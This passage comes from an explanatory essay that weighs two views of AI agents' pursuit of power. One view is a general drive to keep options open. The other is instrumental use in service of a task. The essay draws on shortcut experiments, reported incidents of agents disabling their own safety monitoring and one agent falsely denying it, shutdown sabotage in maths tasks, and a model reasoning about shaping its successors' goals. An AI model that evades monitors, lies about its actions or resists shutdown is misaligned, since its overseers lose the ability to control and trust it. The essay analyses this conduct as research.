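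Two other variants match part of the discriminating test. The rules allow the shortcut in both, but it helps with the task in only one. Excluding the 33 extra cases, the models used the useless shortcut in at most 53 cases, so they ignored it in at least 74% of runs. This is evidence against a strong drive to use whatever is available. But by the same calculation, the models also mostly ignored the permitted shortcut that helped, so they may just have preferred official procedures.

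These variants don't vary what an agent must give up for the shortcut, and the scoring records whether the agent *used* it. An empowerment maximiser in the hall keeps the doors open without going through them. It might likewise value access to a shortcut it never takes, which this experiment would not detect.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tasks to be more ordinary than those in earlier work. They say InstrumentalEval, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), tests instrumental goals more directly than most studies do. But they also say that studies of this kind often cover only one type of behaviour or put the model under a special kind of pressure.

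### Two reports from October 2026

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work, and that one of them then falsely denied it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

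The best explanation so far seems to be that both agents weakened safeguards because they were too eager to finish the task. Both considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. On the any-goal view, an agent can reduce oversight simply because a safeguard appears to conflict with its task. Nothing in the report suggests that either agent sought freedom from monitoring for its own sake or gave up progress on its work to get it. The drive view would gain support if agents removed monitoring that did not affect their task, particularly if removing it took extra effort.

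The false denial is harder to explain. The agent may have lost track of what it had done or been hiding it. Even concealment wouldn't show that the agent had a drive, because an agent could conceal its actions to protect almost any goal that people might stop it from pursuing.

In the other case, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will affect later models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

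This resembles the protection of final goals, one of the standard instrumental goals on the any-goal view. An agent that cares about some outcome has a reason to want its successors to care about it too. The drive view fits less well, because fixing later models' goals reduces the variety of things they might do. Sceptics can point out that the content of the goals matters, since a model that protects what its developers want is not obviously taking power from them. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

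### Instructions, rewards and imitation

An agent may resist shutdown because its instructions seem to require it to keep working. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Follow-up work found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour. If a model is told to finish ten problems and a shutdown notice arrives after the sixth, it is unclear which instruction takes priority. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by stating plainly that the model is allowed to stop.

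A related problem with artificial scenarios is that a model may be playing a character or may realise it is being tested. OpenAI says in a post on its alignment research site that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests. A model that recognised the discriminating test might decline the useless key because it could tell that the experimenters hoped it would.

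Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". This rating means that there is some supporting evidence with significant limitations, not that self-preservation is unlikely. They did not rate any of the studies highly for how well its findings would carry over to real use. They think their selection of studies probably favours striking results, because those attract more attention. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is weak evidence about current models.

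Training that rewards finished tasks can also produce behaviour that looks like a drive. An agent that has often succeeded by getting around obstacles may treat a safeguard as another one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that longer tasks give the agent more chances to do so. The company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways earlier tests had not caught.

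Longer tasks can produce more incidents even if the agent's tendencies stay the same. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step has about a 10% chance of taking at least one in a 100-step task, but more than a 99% chance in a 5,000-step task. Testing whether an agent keeps options that are useless for its task helps distinguish a drive to keep options open from keeping them to finish the task, but not from a habit left over from training.

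Language models may also imitate people, since they learn from text in which people save money, keep spare keys and ask for more access than they need. A model that buys the useless key might be repeating that pattern without valuing options or working out what the key is for.

Experimenters could check this by adapting Brändle and colleagues' scrambled game, replacing keys, money and accounts with invented objects that have no human associations. Unlike the people who played with scrambled pictures, the model would need a full explanation of what each object does so that it could work out which ones gave it more options. If it gave something up for useless options only when they had familiar names, imitation would be the more likely explanation. If it gave up just as much for the invented ones, and more when they opened more possibilities, that would be much better evidence of a drive.
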